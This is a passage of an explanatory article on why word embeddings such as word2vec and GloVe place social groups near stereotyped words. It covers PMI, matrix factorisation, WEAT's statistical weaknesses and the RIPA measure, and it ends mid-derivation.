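# Why word embeddings place social groups near stereotyped words: the roles of context and word frequency

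## What are word embeddings, and what stereotyped associations were found in them?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A computer program learns these numbers only from a large body of text, called the corpus. Words that people use in similar ways receive similar vectors, so engineers have used embeddings to represent word meaning in web search, sentiment analysis and many other applications. In 2016 and 2017, two groups of researchers showed that these vectors also reflect social stereotypes. The vector for "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he", and European-American first names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names were.

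Researchers call such a measured difference in association a bias. Some of these biases are harmful stereotypes, while others are harmless or true, like the link between "ovarian cancer" and "she".

### From text to vectors

Word embeddings are built from co-occurrences. A program goes through the corpus and records which words appear within a set distance of each other, called the context window. A typical window is ten words. In "the nurse said she was tired", "nurse" co-occurs with "she" and "tired". Methods such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) condense billions of these co-occurrences into one vector per word, often of 300 numbers.

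To compare two vectors, we first multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results to get their dot product. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose, using invented two-number vectors, that "nurse" is (3, 4) and "doctor" is (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "tractor" is (4, −3), its dot product and cosine similarity with "nurse" are both 0, which means the two vectors are at a right angle. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so changing "nurse" to (6, 8) would double its dot product with "doctor" but leave their cosine similarity at 0.96. A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest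 cosine similarity to it.

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which every word has a single vector. The name Will therefore shares its vector with the verb. Models such as BERT and GPT compute contextual embeddings, which give a word a new vector each time it appears. Static embeddings came first, and the founding studies of bias used them. Researchers then extended the tests to contextual models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) traces that history from 2019, when one group compared vectors for whole sentences and another proposed using only the vector of the word being tested.

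### Why raw counts mislead

It might seem enough to count how often "nurse" appears with "she" and how often with "he". Such a count goes wrong when one pronoun is much commoner than the other. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would do so if each turned up independently of the other:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

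Here P(x, y) is the share of all word-context pairs that consist of x and y, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each word. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as they would by chance.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 word-context pairs, "nurse" appears in 500, "she" in 10,000 and "he" in 40,000. "Nurse" occurs 40 times with each pronoun, so the raw counts are equal. By chance alone, "nurse" would be expected to occur 5 times with "she" (500 × 10,000 / 1,000,000) and 20 times with "he". The actual counts are 8 times and 2 times the expected ones, so the PMI of "nurse" is higher with "she" than with "he" by log 8 − log 2 = log 4.

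PMI does not correct every problem with counting co-occurrences, because people tend to leave out what is expected and mention the exception. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out that "male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse", and that "female quarterback" is more frequent than "male quarterback". Judged by direct co-occurrence, which they call first-order evidence, "nurse" would be a more masculine word than "quarterback". Yet in the embedding they studied, "nurse" was closer to the female words. They explained that embeddings draw on second-order association, in which two words become similar when they appear in similar contexts, whether or not they appear together, so "nurse" can resemble "she" because of the other words that surround both.

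### Analogies and occupations

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. Such embeddings were already famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. They could complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" because the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

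To go beyond single examples, the team had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he". The program scored each pair by the cosine between the pair's vector difference and the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". It considered only pairs of fairly similar words, whose vectors were at most 60 degrees apart. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of 150 analogies. At least five of the ten called 72 of the analogies appropriate to gender, including queen–king and waitress–waiter. At least five saw a gender stereotype in 29 others, such as sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and cupcakes–pizzas.

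The analogy search was slanted because it could only return pairs of different words. It could never answer that she is to doctor as he is to doctor, because the difference between a word and itself is a vector of zeros, which has no direction to compare. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) accepted that embeddings contain human biases, but argued that analogies are a poor way to detect them and that the usual ways of running analogies had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others.

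A second measurement by Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids this objection because it doesn't involve searching for pairs. They projected occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she", measuring how far each word's vector extends along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. The positions correlated with how many crowd workers called each occupation stereotyped (a rank correlation of 0.51). A GloVe embedding trained on web pages ordered the occupations in much the same way (0.81), so the pattern was not just a quirk of one corpus or one program.

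A single pair of words is a noisy measure of gender, though, because words can have other meanings. "Grandfather" is also a verb in legal English, and "man" can mean everybody. The team therefore took the differences within ten such pairs, including "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man", and extracted the one direction that accounted for most of what those differences had in common. Later researchers call this kind of direction the gender direction.

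### The Word Embedding Association Test

The other founding study adapted a test from psychology, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, people sort words as fast as they can, and they respond faster when two ideas they associate require the same response. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, reused the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction times with cosine similarities to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

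WEAT takes four sets of words. In the simplest case X and Y hold group words, such as European-American and African-American first names, and A and B hold attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each group word w receives a score, its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

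d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools X and Y, divides the pool into two new sets of equal size in every possible way, and calculates the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the original one. Two sets of eight names allow 12,870 divisions, but two sets of 32 allow more than 10¹⁸, too many to try. The supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* explain that Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 divisions at random, fitted a normal curve to the results, and calculated the p-value from its tail. Very small p-values such as 10⁻⁸ therefore depend on the assumption that the statistic follows a normal curve.

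The embedding was GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web text. All ten tests gave the expected association:

| Sets compared (X and Y) | Tested against (A and B) | Effect size d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European-American and African-American names (32 each) | Pleasant and unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
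| European-American and African-American names (16 each) | Pleasant and unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| European-American and African-American names (16 each) | Pleasant and unpleasant (8 words each) | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Maths and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
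| Mental and physical disease | Temporary and permanent | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

The maths and science tests reverse the roles, with the gender terms as A and B and the school subjects as X and Y, but the arithmetic is the same. The shorter lists of 16 names come from a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 identical résumés and were 50% more likely to offer an interview when the name was European-American. Some of the African-American names on the psychologists' lists were too rare in the corpus to use, so the researchers dropped them and removed an equal number of European-American names.

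Caliskan and colleagues also compared embeddings with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's vector and female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the corresponding correlation was 0.84. In a longer draft, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) reported that repeating the experiments with word2vec and Google News again produced large, significant effects throughout.

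### Searching without a word list

WEAT can find only the biases that a researcher thinks to test for. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, removed that restriction with a program that took thousands of first names from United States birth records and sorted them into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors. The program used no information about race or religion, yet the groups differed sharply in sex, age and ethnicity. In one group, 70% of the people with those names were Hispanic. The program also sorted the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or crime. For each group of names, it then picked the three words in each category that were most strongly associated with that group.

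A search for the strongest associations will always find some, even in random data. To account for this, the team rotated all the word vectors at random while leaving the names in place, reran the whole selection, and repeated this 10,000 times. They kept an association only if it was stronger than nearly all the random versions, after also correcting for the number of tests.

The program found significant associations in three public embeddings: 235 in word2vec, 160 in fastText (a relative of word2vec trained on web text) and 442 in GloVe. Many were innocuous, such as "kosher" with Israeli names, but others were offensive. In the word2vec embedding, "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported" were associated with the mostly Hispanic group, and "aggravated robbery" with a mostly male group in which the share of Black people was well above average. The fastText results included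 racial slurs.

To see whether these links matched stereotypes people recognise, the researchers asked crowd workers to match the words to the groups of names, with about eight groups to choose from on average. In the strongest dozen tests for each embedding, the workers' most common choice agreed with the program 72% of the time for word2vec, 80% for fastText and 48% for GloVe, compared with roughly one in eight for guessing. The method found no Asian-American group from first names, although it did from surnames, and it would miss any minority whose names are not distinctive.

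### Reading a WEAT score

Researchers still use WEAT. For instance, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies a WEAT-type score to embeddings of historical Japanese texts. The score is easy to misread because it summarises four sets of similarities in one number.

A positive d means that X leans towards A over B more than Y does, but Y need not be close to B. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) examined the average cosines behind the original ten tests. European-American names had a cosine of 0.12 with pleasant words and 0.09 with unpleasant ones, while African-American names had cosines of −0.01 and 0.00. The test therefore shows a large effect for race even though African-American names are close to neither list. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that these names were too rare in the corpus to form associations with either, but they inferred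 this from the cosines, and confirming it would require counting the names. In the age test, the names of both young and old people leaned towards pleasant words, the young people's names more strongly. The career and family result comes mostly from the women's names, which had cosines of 0.09 with career words and 0.23 with family words, while the men's names were about equally close to career words (0.18) and family words (0.16). Only the tests of flowers against insects and instruments against weapons showed the pattern readers tend to imagine, in which each set is clearly associated with its own attribute.

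A large d also does not imply a large gap. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, d cannot exceed 2, and it approaches 2 whenever the two sets separate cleanly, even if the distance between them is tiny. Wolfe and colleagues found that maths words were closer to male than to female terms by only 0.01, and arts words closer to female terms by 0.01, yet d was above 1.

The p-value is the probability that a random regrouping of these particular names would produce an association at least as strong, so it describes the words tested rather than people, and it depends on how many names there are. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) accordingly warns that a large effect size does not guarantee stronger statistical significance. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the short word lists that most studies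 use and their lack of neutral control words. The choice of words can also change the result considerably. When Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, replaced the eight names per sex with a much longer list of baby names, most of the gap between male and female names in their association with work and family disappeared.

A WEAT score also does not reliably predict how a program built on the embedding will behave. Wolfe and colleagues cite work in which the scores did not track bias in practical language tasks, although other studies, mostly of models that combine images and text, have found a connection.

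### Contexts, frequency and method

There are several possible reasons why African-American names get a less favourable score than European-American ones. Writers may use them in more negative contexts. The names may be too rare for training to place their vectors near pleasant words. The training method, or the cosine measure, may also turn a slight difference in the text into a large one. The same explanations are possible for the association between "nurse" and "she", and the founding studies did little to show which are correct.

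The most natural explanation is that embeddings pick up these associations from the contexts in which words appear. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes embeddings as preserving problematic relationships already in the training data. If journalists write about nurses in the same terms as women, a faithful summary of their articles will place the two close together. The match with employment figures fits this explanation, and Sutton and colleagues found a similar but weaker match in Britain, with a correlation of 0.57 across 62 occupations. But because job statistics describe the world rather than the corpus, the correlation doesn't show which sentences gave the vectors their positions.

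Frequency could matter even where contexts are neutral. A program builds a rare name's vector from only a handful of sentences, but it builds the vector for "he" from millions of uses in all kinds of contexts. Groups of names often differ in how common they are, so comparing groups may partly mean comparing common words with rare ones, and WEAT does not correct for this.

The method can affect the results during both training and measurement. Caliskan and colleagues observed that embeddings considerably amplify the signal in simple co-occurrence statistics, and that earlier pilot experiments with raw co-occurrence had given much weaker results. Amplification may reveal a real pattern that counts obscure, or it may overstate a faint one. Measurement relies on cosine similarity, which works best when vectors spread evenly in all directions. In many embeddings they cluster in a few directions,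 a property called anisotropy, which makes unrelated words look alike. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, reran the ten tests on seven models, static and contextual, after a transformation that evens out the spread. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance, eight of them in the tests of race, and 10 gained it. In a GloVe embedding smaller than the one Caliskan and colleagues had used, the effect for the longest lists of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24, while the effect for career and family changed little, from 1.72 to 1.63.

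The corrected scores are not necessarily more accurate. There is a fair case for them in GloVe, because the transformation also brought its cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation on one standard benchmark from 0.48 to 0.59. The case is weaker for word2vec, where the same correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

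## How do a word's contexts decide its neighbours?

Researchers now understand most of how word2vec and GloVe turn a word's contexts into a vector, a process through which embeddings could pick up stereotypes. Both methods fit dot products to co-occurrence statistics, and words with similar statistics end up with similar vectors even if they never appear side by side.

### Real pairs and random pairs

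Word2vec first turns the corpus into pairs, each made of a word and one of its neighbours, called a context. With a window of two words on each side, "the tired nurse comforted children" gives "nurse" the contexts "the", "tired", "comforted" and "children". *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) describes how the software departs from this scheme. It picks a new window size for each word, anywhere from one up to the maximum, so immediate neighbours count most. It also removes very rare words and many occurrences of very common ones before forming the pairs, so the window reaches content words further away, which makes the resulting similarities more topical.

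Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a context. This is because a word such as "dog" rarely appears near another "dog", so that pair should get a low score, but the dot product of a vector with itself can never be negative. After training, engineers usually keep only the word vectors.

Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the form of word2vec that researchers have analysed most, learns to tell real pairs from random ones. It calculates the probability that a pair came from the corpus from the dot product of the word vector w and the context vector c:

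P(real | w, c) = σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a dot product of 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05. For each real pair, training adjusts the vectors to raise the value of

log σ(w·c) + k · E[ log σ(−w·c′) ]

The first term grows with the real pair's dot product. The second term covers k random contexts c′, often 5 or 15, which the program draws from the vocabulary and treats as wrong answers. E is the average over these draws, and σ(−w·c′) is the probability that the pair is random. The full objective sums this expression over every pair in the corpus.

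Goldberg and Levy pointed out that without the random pairs, training could make all the vectors identical, with dot products of about 40, and so classify every pair as real with near certainty. The program draws common words more often than rare ones, but it first raises each word's frequency to the power 3/4, which slightly increases rare words' share of the draws. In a vocabulary of two words with shares of 90% and 10%, the rarer one would make up 16% of the draws.

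### The matrix behind SGNS

Nothing in this objective mentions PMI. The same two researchers found it there in a second paper: Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product is best for a given pair. They collected every term of the objective that involves the pair, assuming that the program draws random contexts in proportion to their plain frequency:

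ℓ = N · log σ(w·c) + k · N₀ · log σ(−w·c)

Here N is the number of times the pair occurs, and N₀ is the number of times it would occur by chance, given how common w and c are. Setting the derivative with respect to w·c to zero gives

w·c = log (N / N₀) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the invented corpus from the previous section, "nurse" occurs 40 times with each pronoun, while chance predicts 5 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". If k is 5, training includes about 25 random pairs of "nurse" with "she" and 100 of "nurse" with "he". The odds that a nurse–she pair is real are therefore 40 to 25, and the best dot product is the logarithm of those odds, 0.47. For "he", the odds are 40 to 100 and the best dot product is −0.92. The two dot products differ by 1.39, or log 4, which is also the difference in PMI. Changing k shifts both dot products by the same amount.

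The values of PMI minus log k can be arranged in a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. SGNS never builds this matrix, but it implicitly factorises it by searching for word vectors and context vectors whose dot products reproduce those values.

Reproducing every cell exactly would need very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so there are about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-number vectors contain only about 190 million numbers, so most cells can only be approximately right. Because of the counts in the formula for ℓ, a mistake on a frequent pair is penalized more than a mistake on a rare one, so the larger errors tend to fall on rare pairs.

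Levy and Goldberg also skipped the neural training, replaced the negative cells with zeros, and compressed the matrix directly with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation to a matrix for a given number of dimensions. The best SVD vectors matched human judgements of word similarity slightly better than the best SGNS vectors did (a rank correlation of 0.735 against 0.716 on one benchmark). They did much worse on grammatical analogies, solving 45% against 63% for SGNS. Word similarity, at least, doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to neural training.

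### The GloVe objective

GloVe starts from the counts themselves. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities carry meaning better than the probabilities do. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. "Water", which is related to both, had a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which is related to neither, had 0.96. A ratio of probabilities becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, and vectors represent differences naturally. GloVe therefore minimises

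J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i·c_j + b_i + b′_j − log X_ij)²

X_ij is the number of times word j appears in the context of word i, and w_i and c_j are their vectors. Each word has a bias term b_i and each context has a bias term b′_j, which can account for some words having high counts with everything. These terms are unrelated to social bias. If they accounted fully for each word's frequency, the dot product would equal the PMI up to a constant, but training can give them other values.

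The weight f(X_ij) is (X_ij/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs once has a weight of 0.03, and a pair that occurs ten times has a weight of 0.18. Pairs that never occur have a weight of zero, so GloVe ignores them, whereas SGNS can draw them as random pairs and push their vectors apart.

### Similar contexts, similar vectors

Both objectives compare a word with a context, whereas WEAT and the nearest-neighbour lists compare a word with another word. The dot product of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "she" reflects first-order association, while the cosine between the word vectors for "nurse" and "she" mainly reflects second-order association, or shared contexts.

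In an invented example, three words have these association scores with four contexts:

| | caring | children | machine | salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The dot product of "nurse" and "woman" is 2×2 + 1×2 = 6, and dividing by the lengths √6 and √8 gives a cosine of 0.87. For "nurse" and "man" the dot product is 2, both lengths are √6, and the cosine is 0.33. The table has no column for "woman" or "man", so direct co-occurrence does not affect these cosines.

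Unlike this table, an embedding with a few hundred dimensions cannot keep a separate record of every context. In 2014 it was not obvious why its vectors should preserve such similarities, and Goldberg and Levy wrote that they "don't really know" why SGNS produces good word representations.

The factorisation gives part of the answer. If two words have identical rows in the matrix and the vectors reproduce it exactly, both words must have the same dot product with every context vector. Their word vectors must then be identical, as long as the context vectors point in enough different directions. This argument doesn't extend to rows that are merely similar, because one could stretch all the word vectors along some direction and shrink the context vectors to match, which would change the angles between words but leave every dot product in the matrix unchanged. SVD avoids this problem because,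 with its usual scaling, the dot products between word vectors equal those between the rows of the compressed matrix. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that similar rows produce similar word vectors in SGNS.

Compression can also give similar vectors to two words that share no contexts, which the full table cannot do. "Caring" and "compassionate" appear with many of the same words, so their columns in the table are nearly alike, and a single dimension can represent both with little error. A word that appears only with "caring" and another that appears only with "compassionate" then receive similar vectors.

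Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde confirmed this with artificial data in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019). They invented ten words that shared no context words but whose context words shared contexts with each other, and ten control words with no overlap at either level. In an uncompressed matrix of positive PMI values, the average cosine was zero in both groups. After SVD, it was 1.0 for the words with indirectly related contexts and zero for the controls. With SGNS, it was 1.0 for the first group and 0.21 for the controls. Real words don't separate this cleanly, and the size of the effect depended on how the researchers built the data. Still, the experiment shows that a stereotyped word can end up near a group because writers describe both in related vocabulary, even if the two share no context words.

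Some systems add a word's two vectors together instead of discarding the context vector. The dot product of two such sums has four terms, two of which multiply a word vector by a context vector, so it partly reflects direct co-occurrence. How much a cosine depends on direct co-occurrence and how much on shared contexts therefore varies with whether the vectors were added, which users of a published embedding may not notice.

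### Why one direction can represent gender

Similar contexts explain why "nurse" might be near "woman". They do not yet explain why the difference between "woman" and "man" should match the difference between "queen" and "king", which the whole idea of a gender direction depends on. The explanation begins by subtracting two PMI values for the same context c:

PMI(woman, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [ P(c | woman) / P(c | man) ]

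If the embedding reproduces the matrix, this number is also the dot product of the vector for c with the difference "woman" minus "man". If every context favours "queen" over "king" by the same ratio as it favours "woman" over "man", then "queen" minus "king" has the same dot product with every context vector as "woman" minus "man". The two differences are therefore the same vector.

Researchers had already found the exact conditions for linear analogies, but had not explained why language would meet them. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proved that, when embeddings reproduce the matrix perfectly, an analogy holds over a set of word pairs only if a shifted form of PMI between the two words in each pair is the same for every pair. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason why these regularities arise in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*.

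In their model a word is a bundle of attributes, each with two possible values, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal. With d attributes there are 2^d possible bundles, and the model begins by assuming that a word exists for every one. The central assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · F₁(i, j) · F₂(i, j) · … · F_d(i, j)

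The factor F_k depends only on the two words' values for attribute k. When the two possible values are equally common, F_k is 1 + s if the words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute. The general version also covers cases where one value is rarer than the other.

Suppose, with invented strengths, that gender has s = 0.2 and royalty has s = 0.5. Relative to chance, the words then appear with the context "princess", which is feminine and royal, at these rates:

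| Word | Gender factor | Royalty factor | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| king | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| woman | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| man | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

Relative co-occurrence differs by 0.6 between "queen" and "king" but by only 0.2 between "woman" and "man". In PMI, which is the logarithm of relative co-occurrence, both differences are 0.41. The logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum, so changing a word's gender adds or subtracts the same amount whatever its other attributes are.

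When the values of each attribute are equally common, the PMI of two words is a constant plus one term for each attribute, which is positive if the words match and negative if they differ. A dot product has this form when each attribute has its own axis. Changing one attribute then always moves a word's vector by the same step, so analogies hold exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are. For d attributes, the PMI matrix covers 2^d words but needs at most d + 1 dimensions, so compression can leave the attributes intact. Embeddings of the raw ratios, without the logarithm, give good analogies only under narrower conditions. As the number of dimensions grows, they also pick up patterns for combinations of attributes, which spoil the analogies.

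Korchinski and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia, using the 10,000-word vocabulary and 19,544 analogy questions in 13 families. The version with logarithms did better on average, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions, as the model predicts. The assumption that every bundle of attributes has a word is unrealistic, but it matters little. Analogies still worked very well in a simulation with 12 attributes after the researchers added noise and deleted 85% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the matrix. The model also explains why analogies still work when researchers remove the matching word pairs from the corpus.

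### What word2vec learns first

The attribute model assumes that an embedding captures the strongest patterns in the PMI matrix. It was unclear whether word2vec does this, because simply compressing that matrix with SVD gives poor results. One reason is that PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that rarely occur together, and SVD then uses much of its capacity to fit them.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approached the problem from the other side. They replaced the SGNS objective with a simpler one that is nearly equal to it when the dot products are small, gave each word a single vector for both its roles, and chose weights that balance frequent and infrequent pairs. With these changes they could solve the training process exactly. The vectors no longer approximate PMI itself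 but a related quantity:

M(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ]

M is the difference between the actual and chance rates of co-occurrence, divided by their average. For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. In the invented corpus, "nurse" and "she" co-occur eight times as often as chance predicts, so their M is 1.56 and their PMI is 2.08. A pair that never co-occurs has an M of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

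The eigenvectors of M are patterns that each assign a number to every word in the vocabulary. According to the solution, training that starts from very small random vectors learns the strongest pattern first, then the next strongest, and so on until it has used all the available dimensions. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. On Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns corresponded to people's names, government and geography. By the hundredth pattern, the words no longer had an obvious theme.

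The simplified method is close to the real one. The researchers trained 200-number vectors on two billion words of Wikipedia and compared them on analogies and on two benchmarks of word similarity, MEN and WordSim353:

| Embedding | Analogies solved | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (SGNS) | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified objective | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M, compressed directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
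| Positive PMI, compressed | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, compressed | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe, and their exact solution covers only the version with one vector per word. In that version, the dot product of "nurse" and "she" approximates the matrix cell for that pair, so their direct co-occurrence has an effect. But that cell is one of 100 million, and the leading patterns summarise the whole matrix.

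The team also found that differences such as "man" minus "woman" and "king" minus "queen" each combined a few leading patterns with many weak ones. Across the word pairs of one relation, the differences behaved like random vectors with a shared component added. As training adds patterns, it first captures more of the shared component and later adds mostly noise. The gender direction is therefore better seen as the average of many imperfect differences than as an axis on which all gendered pairs line up. This supports Bolukbasi and colleagues' decision to extract the direction from ten pairs instead of relying on "he" and "she" alone.

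### From analogies to stereotypes

Neither Korchinski and colleagues nor Karkada and colleagues tested stereotypes. About half of the analogy questions they used concern grammar, as in "good is to best as smart is to smartest", and many of the others concern facts such as capital cities. Their accounts can reasonably extend to "nurse", because the mathematics is the same for a word that is feminine by definition and one that writers merely use in feminine contexts. If "nurse" appears in the same contexts as feminine words, its vector will lean in the same direction as theirs. But several of the assumptions seem weaker for "nurse" than for "queen".

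Korchinski and colleagues' model gives each attribute two values. "Queen" is feminine and "king" is masculine, but "nurse" is neither, and its association with women is a matter of degree. The researchers note that their model extends easily to attributes with more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) later treated continuous attributes such as the time of year, and found the geometry they predicted in both word embeddings and large language models. A continuous scale of femininity would fit occupations better, though these papers do not examine one.

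Independence is harder to defend because it requires gender to change a word's contexts by the same ratios whether the word refers to a monarch, a nurse or a police officer. Writers who remark on a "male nurse" but not on a "male surgeon" violate this assumption. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, warned that "policewoman" minus "policeman" may not equal "woman" minus "man", so a direction built from one pair need not capture gender in the other. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for this mismatch in a simple model with two attributes. If the interaction between the attributes is a quarter as strong as the attribute of interest, the cosine between the two differences falls from 1 to 0.6. They derived this for small neural networks trained on labelled examples, so the figure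 is only a rough guide for word embeddings.

Words with several senses also cause trouble, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge with the example of "bank". Many first names have this problem because they are also surnames, places or ordinary words. Names raise a further difficulty in the account of Karkada and colleagues, where the strongest pattern is shared by names like Jones, Scott and Gary. The differences between European-American and African-American names must then lie mostly in weaker patterns, which are learned later in training and contain more noise.

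## Does training strengthen the associations in the text?

Training appears to strengthen some gender associations but not others. In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared a word2vec embedding with the Wikipedia text it was trained on. Words such as "queen" and "nurse" were on average about twice as gendered in the embedding as their co-occurrences predicted, while randomly chosen neutral words were no more gendered than predicted. The size of the increase is uncertain because it depends on two estimated constants and on how the researchers selected the words.

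### Why WEAT cannot measure strengthening

To find out whether training strengthens an association, one has to measure it in the text and in the vectors on the same scale. WEAT's effect size is no help, because it divides the gap between two sets of words by the spread of their scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong when every set holds a single word. Call the scores of the two words being compared s₁ and s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

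d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

Unless the scores are exactly equal, the effect size is as large as it can be. Some of their examples:

| X and Y | A and B | Gap in scores | Effect size d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door and curtain | masculine and feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 |
| door and curtain | woman and man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 |
| door and curtain | girlish and boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 |
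| dog and cat | womanly and manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

"Door" is more masculine than "curtain" in the first row and more feminine in the second, with the maximum effect both times. The p-values are also uninformative, because two single words can be arranged in only two ways, so p must be 0 or 0.5.

With longer lists of equal size, the formula becomes

d = Δ / √(v + Δ²/4)

where Δ is the gap between the two sets' average scores and v is the average variance within a set. For single words v is zero, which forces d to 2 or −2. Suppose the two words in X score 0.03 and 0.01 and the two in Y score 0.00 and −0.02. Then Δ is 0.03, v is 0.0001 and d is 1.66. Longer lists therefore make d depend on how well the words in a set agree, and they average out the peculiarities of a word like "girlish". But scores ten times smaller would still give a d of 1.66, so the problem of scale remains.

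Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of this proof and partly because the test requires attribute words to be equally common. The proof covers only one-word sets, which Caliskan and colleagues did not use.

### An association measure that counts can predict

The replacement they proposed is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It measures how far a word's vector w extends along the line between two group words x and y, such as "man" and "woman":

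RIPA(w) = w·(x − y) / |x − y|

The bars stand for length. The value is positive when w leans towards x and negative when it leans towards y. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already projected occupations onto the line between "he" and "she" in much the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues added a way to calculate the value that the co-occurrence counts predict.

As in the previous section, if the embedding reproduces the PMI matrix exactly, a difference in PMI is both a dot product and a log ratio. With x_c and y_c as the context vectors of x and y, this gives

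w·(x_c − y_c) = PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y) = log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

P(w | x) is the share of x's contexts that consist of w. RIPA uses the word vectors of x and y, however, not their context vectors. To connect them, Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that the two kinds of vector are proportional, so that x_c = λx for every word, with the same positive number λ. The distance between x and y then also follows from the counts:

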